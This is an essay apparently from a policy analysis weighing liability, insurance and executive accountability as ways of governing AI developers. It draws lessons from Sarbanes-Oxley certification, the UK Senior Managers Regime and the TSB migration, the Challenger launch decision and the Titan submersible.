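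An insurer of AI developers would probably need access like that Anthropic has given METR, and staff who could judge the evidence. It would also need the power to refuse coverage. Weil accepts that a developer who cannot find affordable insurance, or raise enough capital to cover itself, "can’t deploy the system". He calls this a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. In practice, an insurer could stop a release by refusing coverage, so the leading proposal for governing AI through liability includes a procedural safeguard.

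The size of the possible harm also limits what an insurance requirement can do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US nuclear operators together provide roughly $16 billion of cover for an accident, and the act caps their liability at that amount. Weil rejects such a cap for AI because it would leave the public bearing the worst risks. But no insurance market could plausibly cover $1 trillion in harm. Requiring full cover would therefore in effect ban the most dangerous models. If a legislature accepted less, developers would have little financial reason to worry about any harm above the required amount.

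## Laws that make executives answer: Sarbanes-Oxley and the UK Senior Managers Regime

Some people want personal accountability for AI decisions, and legislators have already tried it in finance. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of every American public company must personally certify its accounts. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, named executives answer to regulators for particular parts of a bank. Both laws followed scandals in which leaders said they had not known what their companies were doing. Regulators can enforce both without waiting for a victim to sue, which avoids some of the weaknesses of ordinary liability.

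### What American executives sign

Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, now in the U.S. Code as *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report the company files. Each must certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

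They must also certify that they are responsible for internal controls, the checks a company uses to make sure its figures are right. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7241*, the officers must have designed the controls so that important information reaches them, and evaluated those controls within the 90 days before the report. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by key employees. A chief executive whose company has no such controls cannot honestly sign, even if she is sure that the accounts are correct.

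Section 906 requires a further written statement from the same two officers. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the legal requirements faces up to a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and twenty years if she does so "willfully", according to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*. The distinction is puzzling because both offences require this knowledge. Courts in other criminal cases often take "willfully" to mean that the person also knew she was breaking the law.

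Carelessness is not enough for either offence. An executive who signs false accounts because she never asked questions commits no crime under section 906, unless she deliberately avoided finding out. The Park doctrine is harsher, since an executive can be guilty over a dirty warehouse she knew nothing about.

### Chains of signatures

The chief executive of a large company cannot check its accounts herself, so she must rely on other people's work. Many companies responded to section 302 with chains of sub-certification. The manager of each unit signs a statement that its figures are right and its controls work. The manager's superior relies on that statement when signing a similar one, and so on up to the chief executive.

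Lawyers encouraged executives to prepare carefully. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* advised that the process leading up to the signature should be rigorous, informed and "demonstrable". A demonstrable process matters as much to the signer as to investors, because records of it are her best defence if the accounts turn out to be wrong.

Zito (2020) wrote in *SOX302 Certifications* that senior managers universally revile the certifications and the accompanying report on internal controls, especially at smaller companies. This is a lawyer's generalisation, not a survey, but the complaint is informative because signing a form costs almost nothing. The law would have been cheap to obey if executives could have relied on their own honesty and judgement, but most of the expense comes from building and testing the controls that make it safe to sign.

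But if every manager in a sub-certification chain relies on the one below, they can all sign off on a mistake or a lie from the bottom without anybody checking it. The chain also lets the person at the top blame someone below.

### The HealthSouth trial

Richard Scrushy founded HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation hospitals. Its staff overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion over several years, and in 2003 Scrushy became the first chief executive charged under the new certification rules. Fifteen former HealthSouth executives pleaded guilty, including all five people who had served as its finance chief. The five testified that Scrushy had known about the fraud. His lawyers replied that the five had hidden it from him and were lying to get shorter sentences. In June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

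Five finance chiefs said they had told Scrushy, and prosecutors will seldom have stronger evidence of what an executive knew. The trial took place in his home city, where he was a well-known donor to charities and churches, and another jury might have convicted him. Still, the case shows how hard it can be to convict the person at the top under a law that requires proof of knowledge, since that person rarely handles the figures.

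The requirement to sign seems to have had more effect on one of his subordinates. Weston Smith, the finance chief in August 2002, testified that he at first refused to certify the accounts and threatened to resign. He then signed, but the following March he went to prosecutors, and he later went to prison for his part in the fraud. Fear of signing may therefore have helped expose the fraud, although it did not stop Smith from certifying false accounts first.

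Shareholders also sued Scrushy in civil court, where the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. In 2009 an Alabama judge held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay them about $2.9 billion, nearly all of which he was unable to pay.

### Whether certification changed anything

In June 2002, a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, ordered the leaders of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were correct. Most had to do so by August 14. Some filed early, some filed on the last day, and a few failed to certify. These differences let economists measure how much investors valued the sworn statements.

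Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, compared share prices and trading for companies that certified and companies that did not. They concluded that certification had no meaningful effect on either. Investors apparently already knew which companies had suspect accounts, so they learned little from the other companies' oaths.

In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2006), Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that shares in the 42 banking groups covered by the order rose roughly 0.3% to 0.6% more than expected when the groups certified their financial statements. Outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans, so they may learn more from a personal assurance about a bank than from one about a retailer. But the sample was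 small, and bank shares were volatile that summer.

Both studies measured what investors thought of the signature, so neither could show whether executives checked their figures more carefully before signing, which matters more here. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) came closer. It examined the accounts of thousands of companies from 1987 to 2005 for signs of two kinds of manipulation. Managers can flatter the accounts through their estimates, for example by assuming more customers will pay their bills, or they can change the business itself to hit a profit target, for example by cutting research or offering discounts late in the year. Manipulated estimates became more common until 2002 and then declined, while changes to the business to hit targets became more common after 2002.

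This pattern fits the idea that executives became careful about what they had to certify. A chief executive who cuts research to reach a target can still sign honestly, because the accounts correctly report a foolish decision. However, the study can't isolate the effect of the signature, because Sarbanes-Oxley also introduced new rules for auditors and boards, and Enron's collapse had frightened executives. It does suggest a problem with Tsetis's expectation that personal exposure will make leaders worry about what isn't on the list, since some of these executives seem to have switched to forms of manipulation that weren't on it.

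### Named managers in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or by pointing to collective decisions. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", it wrote. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) described the regime as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability.

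Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, looks after the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat their customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains the main parts:

- A regulator must approve senior managers before they take up their posts.
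- Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for.
- The firm keeps a responsibilities map, which brings together who manages what and how decisions reach the board.
- Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules, including when they delegate work.

Below the senior managers, firms must certify every year that staff in other risky jobs are fit to do them.

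The map addresses the problem of many hands before anything goes wrong. Stelling and colleagues found that most AI developers had not clearly said who owns each main risk, whereas a British bank that left such a gap would break its regulator's rules. Supervisors can also use the map in everyday work. Sam Woods, the head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, said in 2018 that the regulator would set out its priorities for a firm and ask "which senior manager is on the hook to deliver them".

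A law Parliament passed in 2013 would have made a senior manager guilty of misconduct whenever her firm broke a rule in her area, unless she could prove that she had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The industry objected to this reversed burden of proof, and in October 2015, before the regime began, the government announced that it would drop it. The regulator now has to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. This is fairer to someone who faces a fine and the end of her career, but it makes cases harder to win, since the manager usually knows far more than the regulator about what she did.

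Even under the tougher version, a manager could have defended herself when something went wrong by showing what she had done to prevent it. That would have given her an even stronger reason to set up checks and keep records of them.

### The TSB migration

The closest parallel to signing off a risky AI system is the computer migration at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over in 2015, TSB decided to move its customers to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, designed and managed the move and was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. He had previously been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm.

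The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) shows that TSB had plenty of procedures. Executives had to answer a grid of questions about readiness and store the supporting evidence in a virtual data room. Risk and audit staff gave separate opinions, and outside consultants wrote more than forty reports. Each member of the executive committee attested in writing that their own department was ready. The memorandum recommending the move was 972 pages long. TSB had also shown that it could wait by postponing the move from November 2017, partly at Abarca's urging.

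TSB had warnings about SABIS. The few services it had moved early, including its mobile app and cash machines, all had problems, some caused by faults that testing had missed. In October 2017 the bank's risk chief reported to the board that TSB still could not tell how much risk it was taking on from SABIS's service. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors that had no direct contract with TSB.

On April 4, 2018, SABIS asked its four critical subcontractors to confirm that they were ready, and three had replied by April 5. That day, SABIS wrote to Abarca that a few tests remained but that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". The fourth subcontractor replied on April 10, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option. Nearly all these confirmations came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

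Abarca did not ask for updated confirmations. On April 17 he attested that SABIS was prepared and that it had confirmed it would meet its obligations in time. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The directors relied on his paragraph; SABIS's letter was in the data room but not in their papers.

TSB made the move over the weekend of April 20 to 22, after which it was practically impossible to go back. The data arrived safely, but many customers could not use their accounts online, by phone or in branches. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

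TSB had in effect built a chain of sub-certification. The subcontractors assured SABIS, SABIS assured Abarca, and Abarca assured the board, while the caveats gradually disappeared. An AI company could easily repeat this. Its head of security might tell the board that a model's safeguards are ready because the team building them expects to pass the remaining tests, and the directors would then be relying on a named person's word instead of test results.

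### What the regulator punished

In December 2022 the two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, as Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023) reports. In April 2023, almost five years after the migration, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620, a little over five weeks' pay. It had set the fine at £116,600, or 15% of his annual pay, but reduced it because he agreed to settle. British rules prevent an employer or an insurer from paying such a fine, so he had to pay it himself. The regulator considered increasing the fine to deter others but decided this was unnecessary.

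The regulator found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to make TSB follow the rules on outsourcing. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. He had not made sure the bank formally reassessed SABIS after the early problems, and he had relied too heavily on a letter that partly described SABIS's expectations rather than finished work. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, emphasised the finding that he should not have assured the board in the way he did.

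The regulator judged Abarca on the checks he had left out, although the platform's failure was what drew attention to his conduct. He would probably have had a good defence, even after the failure, if he had questioned the letter, obtained proof that the tests were complete and shown it to the directors. The regulator would probably never have investigated the same conduct if the platform had worked.

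Personal accountability did not make those checks happen. Abarca's responsibility for SABIS was documented, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank. His accountability was exceptionally clear by the standards of the AI companies. That clarity may even have made the directors less careful, since an executive answerable for SABIS had vouched for it. A simple rule that the board must see a supplier's completed test results before counting it as ready would have protected TSB better.

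Legal accountability was also slow in this case. TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, left in September 2018, more than four years before either regulator announced a penalty.

### Few cases and favourable surveys

One failure does not show that the regime is ineffective, because nobody can count the failures it has prevented. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed 140 banks and insurers about the regime's effects, and 120 replied. About 94% of the senior managers who answered said it had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83% said it had improved how they and their immediate colleagues worked.

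Reid pointed out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was less than a tenth of the financial institutions concerned. A sample of 120 could still be informative if representative. The larger problem is that a regulator was asking the people it supervises whether its rules had made them behave better. Few managers would want to answer no, and those who did might have meant only that they had behaved well all along. The regulator itself advised caution about the results.

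It also had some independent evidence. The Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, asked bank employees each year whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This evidence is more convincing because employees have less reason to flatter their leaders. But the mix of banks in the survey changed over those years, and the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

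Half of the firms in the regulator's survey thought the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. People who fear an AI catastrophe might welcome more caution in AI. But some firms attributed part of the caution to uncertainty about what they had to document. A manager who keeps records mainly to protect herself may be no better at noticing danger, although the records could help an investigator later.

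Enforcement has been sparse. The Prudential Regulation Authority opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and the 2020 evaluation, and the cases it had completed mostly concerned conduct under older rules. Firms reported only 16 cases of disciplining senior managers for breaking the conduct rules in about four and a half years, across around 7,850 senior posts. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes, but few of its investigations have led to fines. In one early case, in 2018, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

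A low number of cases could mean that the threat works so well that regulators rarely need to carry it out, or that the threat is weak. Neither the survey nor the case count can show which explanation is right.

### Removing checks and keeping the accountability

Britain is now reducing the procedures around the regime. In July 2025 the government and both regulators began consulting on a simpler version, aiming to halve the burden on firms. Most of the first changes to the regulators' rules took effect in April 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) set out a plan to remove the certification of less senior staff from legislation. The plan would also repeal the detailed statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities and let the regulators decide what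 their own rules should require.

On October 22, 2026, the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people. For some senior posts, notification would replace advance approval, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Firms would still have to vet these managers, who would still have to take reasonable steps and could face penalties. The consultation runs until January 2027, and the changes also depend on a bill that was still before the House of Commons in late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

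For those posts, the regulators are removing an upfront check and relying more on accountability after the event. EconoTimes reported that the FCA itself warned the proposals could raise risk, because regulators would have less information and fewer ways to prevent problems. The FCA cited senior managers' accountability as one of the remaining safeguards. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that unsuitable people could be appointed.

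It is hard to know how much protection advance approval provided. In the year to September 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority received 1,360 applications for senior posts. Firms withdrew 98 of them, and up to then the regulator had never formally rejected anyone. Some firms probably withdrew because they expected a refusal, and others may have avoided proposing doubtful candidates. If advance approval achieved little, the regulators can safely drop it for less critical posts. But firms can reverse these appointments, so such a small-scale substitution would tell us little about whether accountability could replace a test before an irreversible decision.

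### Extending these laws to AI

Suppose a law like section 302 applied to the hypothetical chief executive whose model answered four of twenty dangerous questions. She would have to certify that the company's published account of its tests was accurate. She could do so truthfully by reporting the four answers and saying that she released the model anyway. Sarbanes-Oxley punishes false reports rather than bad decisions, so a similar law would restrain her only if she was unwilling to disclose this publicly.

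A law like the British one would go further, because a regulator could ask whether she had taken reasonable steps to control the danger. She would have almost no defence if the rules required the model to pass the test, but if they did not cover testing, she could argue that reasonable people disagreed about what the test meant. In Abarca's case, the regulator could compare his conduct with established rules on outsourcing, but few such rules exist for AI.

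Certification could still have improved some of Anthropic's reporting. If Amodei and McCandlish had needed to certify that the public version of the August Risk Report contained no misleading omission, they would have had a personal reason to disclose how close the company's estimate was to the threshold.

The requirement to test controls might have helped even more. If an officer had been required to certify every quarter that somebody had evaluated the company's screening software, that officer would have had about three chances to find the gap that Anthropic missed for eleven months.

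## The Challenger launch: a signature in place of an engineering decision

NASA relied on signatures long before Sarbanes-Oxley. Before each space shuttle flight, the companies that built the shuttle's parts certified in writing that the parts were ready, and managers at successively higher levels of NASA reviewed and endorsed the certificates. Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets, supplied its certificates for Challenger without mentioning any problem. On January 27, 1986, the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly in the cold forecast for the morning. About three hours later, a company vice president signed a recommendation to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

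President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June, and the testimony it drew on describe the decision almost minute by minute.

### The evidence about the cold

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The primary ring had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. The secondary ring was an unreliable backup because the rising pressure bent the joint's metal parts apart. Thiokol's engineers thought the backup would probably work in the first 0.17 seconds but had only a slight chance of working after 0.33 seconds. If neither ring sealed, burning gas would escape through the joint and could destroy the shuttle.

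Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly. In 1985 tests, Thiokol squeezed a ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. On the coldest flight so far, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F, and hot gas had blown past the primary ring in two of the joints between segments. The forecast for Challenger's planned launch time was 26°F.

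The evidence had a weakness, because gas had also blown past primary rings on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the boosters from both flights, said the colder flight had left far more soot, and that the soot was blacker. But he couldn't quantify the danger when NASA asked him to.

A simple count of all the flights by temperature would have helped him. That night the managers looked only at flights with ring damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. When the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, the pattern was obvious. The rings had been damaged on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison, and none of their many reviews had required it.

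### A recommendation reversed in half an hour

The teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Thiokol's plant in Utah with the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where the shuttle stood, and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching unless the rings were at 53°F or warmer. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, then asked Joe Kilminster, the vice president who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

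George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch if Thiokol objected. The safeguard was working at this point, since the contractor's refusal was enough to stop the flight.

Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and reportedly asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. He later said the remark had been taken out of context. His point was that the shuttle had flown 24 times without such a rule and might rarely be able to fly with it.

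Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again against launching, using photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then agreed to recommend the launch. According to Boisjoly, no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

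The managers had reasons for their decision: tests had shown that a ring could lose about three times as much material as had burned away on the cold flight and still seal, and they expected the backup to hold if the primary ring was slow to seal. But Mason conceded to the Commission that those tests had not used a moving joint, and the joint's movement was a large part of what worried the engineers.

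Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund said he changed his mind because he and his colleagues slipped that evening into trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and "we were unable to do that". OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts requires staff to pause a test unless they can show that the alarm is false, which guards against this kind of reversal.

### Who would sign

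When Kilminster read out the new recommendation, a NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked Thiokol to put the recommendation in writing and sign it. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, assumed he would be the one to sign and told Mulloy he wouldn't do it. Kilminster signed the page in Utah and faxed it at about 11:45 p.m.

McDonald kept arguing while they waited for the fax. He told the NASA managers that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the temperatures the booster was qualified for. Tsetis expects personal exposure to make people careful, and the thought of having to answer for the launch seems to have made McDonald careful. His caution didn't stop the launch, because someone else could sign instead.

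McDonald told the Rogers Commission that it was "not true at all" that his boss had overruled him. He had chosen not to sign because he thought the decision belonged to the engineers who had the data. Mulloy testified that Kilminster signed all the flight readiness documents. McDonald agreed that Kilminster usually signed the formal ones, but said that Thiokol had dealt with late problems orally and that a written request was not normal. So NASA may not have looked for a more willing signer; it had asked Thiokol for a signature, and another executive there could give it.

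A rule that accepts any authorised signature is much weaker than it looks. Suppose that each of three managers would independently approve an unsafe launch one time in five. The chance that an unsafe launch is approved is 20% if one particular manager must sign, about 49% if any of the three can sign, and less than 1% if all three must sign. Real colleagues influence one another, so the differences would be smaller in practice. Still, Anthropic's requirement that both Amodei and McCandlish approve a Risk Report is stronger in this respect than OpenAI's rule, which lets Altman or anyone he designates approve a release.

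The signature also hid the disagreement. At about 5 a.m., Mulloy and his superior told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Lucas knew some people at Thiokol had at first wanted to wait for 53°F. When asked why he hadn't passed this on, he said he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the temperature would not matter. He also said he would have objected if he had known nearly all the engineers opposed the launch. TSB's directors relied on Abarca's assurance in much the same way.

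The people in charge of the launch heard even less. Late that night Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes and some other hardware in rough seas. McDonald, who overheard part of the call, remembered the equipment being valued at close to $1 million. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings. He told the Rogers Commission that the launch broke no written temperature rule for the joints, so the decision was his to make. The Commission's investigators also learned that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference.

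### Six waivers by one manager

NASA already had a formal reason to stop flying. In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a booster from an April flight and found that the primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. Hot gas had burned through it and begun to erode the backup. In July, Mulloy and a Marshall committee imposed a launch constraint, NASA's term for an open problem that should block further flights until engineers have fixed it or have good grounds to think it won't recur.

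Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He considered it his duty to present the latest evidence before each flight and check that the damage was still within past experience. He blamed the burned ring on a leak test too weak to detect a bad seal. When Rogers asked whether he had ultimate responsibility for waiving launch constraints, Mulloy said yes. NASA therefore had an identified person accountable for the launch constraint, but that person could also waive it.

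NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level. Yet neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, knew about the constraint or the waivers. The Rogers Commission found no mention of them in the flight readiness review briefings. Thiokol's witnesses said they hadn't known about the constraint, although the company's letters cited the record that contained it.

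In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, drafted a request to close the O-ring problems even though the company had not solved them. He told the Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it". McDonald sent the request to NASA seven weeks before he refused to sign for the launch. Mulloy said he had meant to reject it, but on January 23 Marshall's staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed. Five days later, Challenger flew with no constraint on record and no waiver.

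The constraint covered the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was between two booster segments, so enforcing the constraint might not have led NASA to the right fault. It would still have forced people above Mulloy to discuss why O-rings were burning at all.

### Rule-breaking or rule-following

The Commission concluded that the decision to launch was flawed and that the people who made it would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. It blamed Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally, and Thiokol's managers for reversing their position to please a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the charge as a failure to prevent a predictable accident.

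The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first expected to find something similar. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded instead that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, including when they issued waivers. She called the process the normalisation of deviance. People see a warning sign, study it, find a reason to accept it and carry on. The accepted problem then becomes the standard by which they judge the next one, until they calmly take a risk that would have alarmed them at the start. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article on the teleconference, draws particularly on her conclusions.

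The Commission's evidence fits this account well. The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one by 0.053 inches. By 1984, engineers had calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that it would still seal after losing 0.095. They therefore accepted some erosion as safe. A later test raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches. The nozzle ring from the April 1985 flight then turned out to have lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum of 0.090, after which NASA changed the leak test and kept flying.

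The leak test made matters worse. NASA doubled the air pressure it used on the joints between segments to be sure it was testing the rings and not the putty that shielded them from hot gas. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which let jets of gas reach the rings. Inspectors had found damage in these joints on only one of the first nine flights, but after the change they found it on more than half of flights. Engineers at both organisations understood the connection but accepted the damage in return for a more reliable test.

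NASA's reporting rules then filtered out the warnings. Because erosion had happened before, Marshall did not classify it as an anomaly, and the anomaly-tracking system did not alert Aldrich to it. After the cold flight of January 1985, Marshall's managers received an 18-page analysis that identified temperature as a concern. The version that reached the top-level review was a single page that didn't mention temperature.

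Vaughan's account also helps explain the teleconference. NASA's managers expected engineers to support a recommendation with numbers, and they held Boisjoly to that standard. This was sensible in an ordinary review, but it excluded well-founded worries that an experienced engineer could not quantify.

She probably goes too far in clearing the managers of breaking rules. Marshall did not report the constraint upwards as the rules required, and both Lund and McDonald thought the usual burden of proof was reversed that night. But the Commission was probably too confident that better-informed leaders would have stopped the launch. Officials told the Commission this after seven people had died, when they could hardly have said anything else. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the O-ring damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying, and headquarters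 let the flights continue.

If Vaughan is even mostly right, relying on procedure alone is dangerous. An AI company could complete every test and review in its safety framework while accepting slightly worse results from each new model because the previous one had caused no disaster. METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6 showed how easily this can begin. METR accepted Anthropic's claim partly because nothing had gone wrong since the release. Investigators of the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found a similar drift at NASA and contrasted the agency with the US nuclear navy.

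Accountable leaders are subject to drift too, so it is not a reason to rely on them instead. Mulloy was accountable for the boosters and had grown used to the damage along with everyone else. A fixed limit, such as a minimum temperature that managers could not lower on the basis of past successes, would have been a better defence.

### What happened to the people involved

Nobody faced criminal charges. Mulloy and Lucas retired from NASA within months, Mason retired early from Thiokol, and the company reassigned Kilminster and Lund. Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees without admitting liability and continued making the boosters.

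The objectors suffered too. McDonald revealed the teleconference to the Rogers Commission in a closed session on February 10, 1986. Thiokol then took away much of his authority and restored it only after Rogers and members of Congress protested. He later led the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him after he testified, and he went on sick leave and never returned to the company.

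Harsher penalties for the managers might have made little difference, because they had seen damaged O-rings hold on flight after flight and apparently did not expect an accident. The risk of refusing to approve the launch was easier to see, since NASA was Thiokol's customer and McDonald had spent part of that week negotiating Thiokol's next contract. The threat of an inquiry influenced McDonald, who already thought the launch was dangerous. Thiokol's later treatment of him and Boisjoly would have discouraged other engineers with the same worry from speaking up.

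## The Titan submersible: a chief executive who staked his own life

Unlike the managers who approved the Challenger launch, OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, risked his own life as well as other people's. On June 18, 2023, he was piloting Titan, a submersible the American company had built to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, when its hull collapsed about 3,350 metres down. He and the four people with him died instantly.

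The case for replacing procedural safeguards with personal accountability assumes that leaders are careful when they have something to lose. Rush had as strong a reason to get the hull right as any law could have given him, because both his life and his company were at stake. He was the company's co-founder and main investor, and he advanced it $1.85 million in the year before the accident, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025).

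### The safeguards that were missing

Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium ring glued to each end. Deep-diving hulls are usually spheres, which spread the pressure evenly, and engineers knew little about how carbon fibre would hold up over repeated deep dives. Such a novel design needed more checking than usual, but the U.S. Coast Guard found that OceanGate lacked several basic safeguards:

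- OceanGate never had Titan classed, although it had done this for an earlier submersible. A classification society is an outside body that reviews a vessel's design against published standards and sends inspectors to watch the tests.
- Independent engineers did not stay long enough to review the finished design. Boeing carried out a feasibility study and a University of Washington laboratory helped with early work, but both left the project after OceanGate disregarded their advice.
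- Nobody else in the company could reliably stop a dive. OceanGate's safety manual provided for a director of safety, but investigators could not find anyone who held the post, and several employees assumed that Rush did the job by default. The mission director could cancel dives on paper, but reported to Rush, who often overruled him.
- OceanGate had no standard procedure for examining the hull after its sensors recorded something alarming.

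The last gap probably mattered most. In July 2022, at the end of Titan's 80th dive, people on board heard a loud bang. Every working acoustic sensor picked it up, and afterwards the hull deformed differently under pressure. Investigators concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had probably separated. OceanGate had data showing the change but plotted it against time instead of depth, which hid the pattern.

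Titan made three more dives that summer and then spent the winter uncovered in a Newfoundland car park. The storage yard had offered a cover for $1,750, but OceanGate reportedly didn't reply. Titan imploded the next time it descended to the depth of the Titanic.

### Rush's case against classification

OceanGate publicly defended its decision in the post *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019). According to Michigan Public (2023), the company argued that classification covers only the vessel, whereas most accidents come from the operator's procedures and decisions. The Washington Examiner reported that OceanGate also complained that classification societies often take years to approve a new design because they have no existing standards for it.

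The complaint about delay had some merit. The Coast Guard's guidance on submersibles dated from 1993, and the agency would not certify passenger submersibles to dive below 150 feet. After the accident, its investigators acknowledged that such limits may have tempted companies like OceanGate to evade the rules. But the lack of a standard meant that nobody knew how much testing was enough, which was a reason to do more. OpenAI faced a similar gap when Astra reached a threshold for which the company had not yet specified safeguards.

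OceanGate's argument that operators cause most accidents is weaker. If classification prevents most hull failures, operators will cause most of the remaining accidents, so the pattern OceanGate cited may show that classification works. The argument also supports adding checks on the operator's decisions, and OceanGate had too few of those as well.

### What became of the warnings

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations and an experienced submersible pilot, inspected the first version of Titan in January 2018. He listed 26 items that needed attention and wrote that nobody should use the vessel in trials until the company had dealt with them. The next day, in a two-hour meeting with Rush and other managers, he argued for more tests of the hull. Rush said he had hired Lochridge for his careful approach, but that it was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want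 to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days after the meeting.

Lochridge had recommended testing the hull with nobody inside, according to ABC7's *OceanGate whistleblower says he had 'no confidence' in development of Titan sub*. After dismissing him, OceanGate followed some of his advice and lowered the hull to 4,000 metres without a crew that June. But it sued him after he complained of retaliation to the federal workplace safety agency. The agency, which had a backlog, never began its investigation, and its email about the case did not reach the right person at the Coast Guard. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December. He had told colleagues in emails quoted by Fortune (2024) that he feared Rush would kill "himself and others in the quest to boost his ego".

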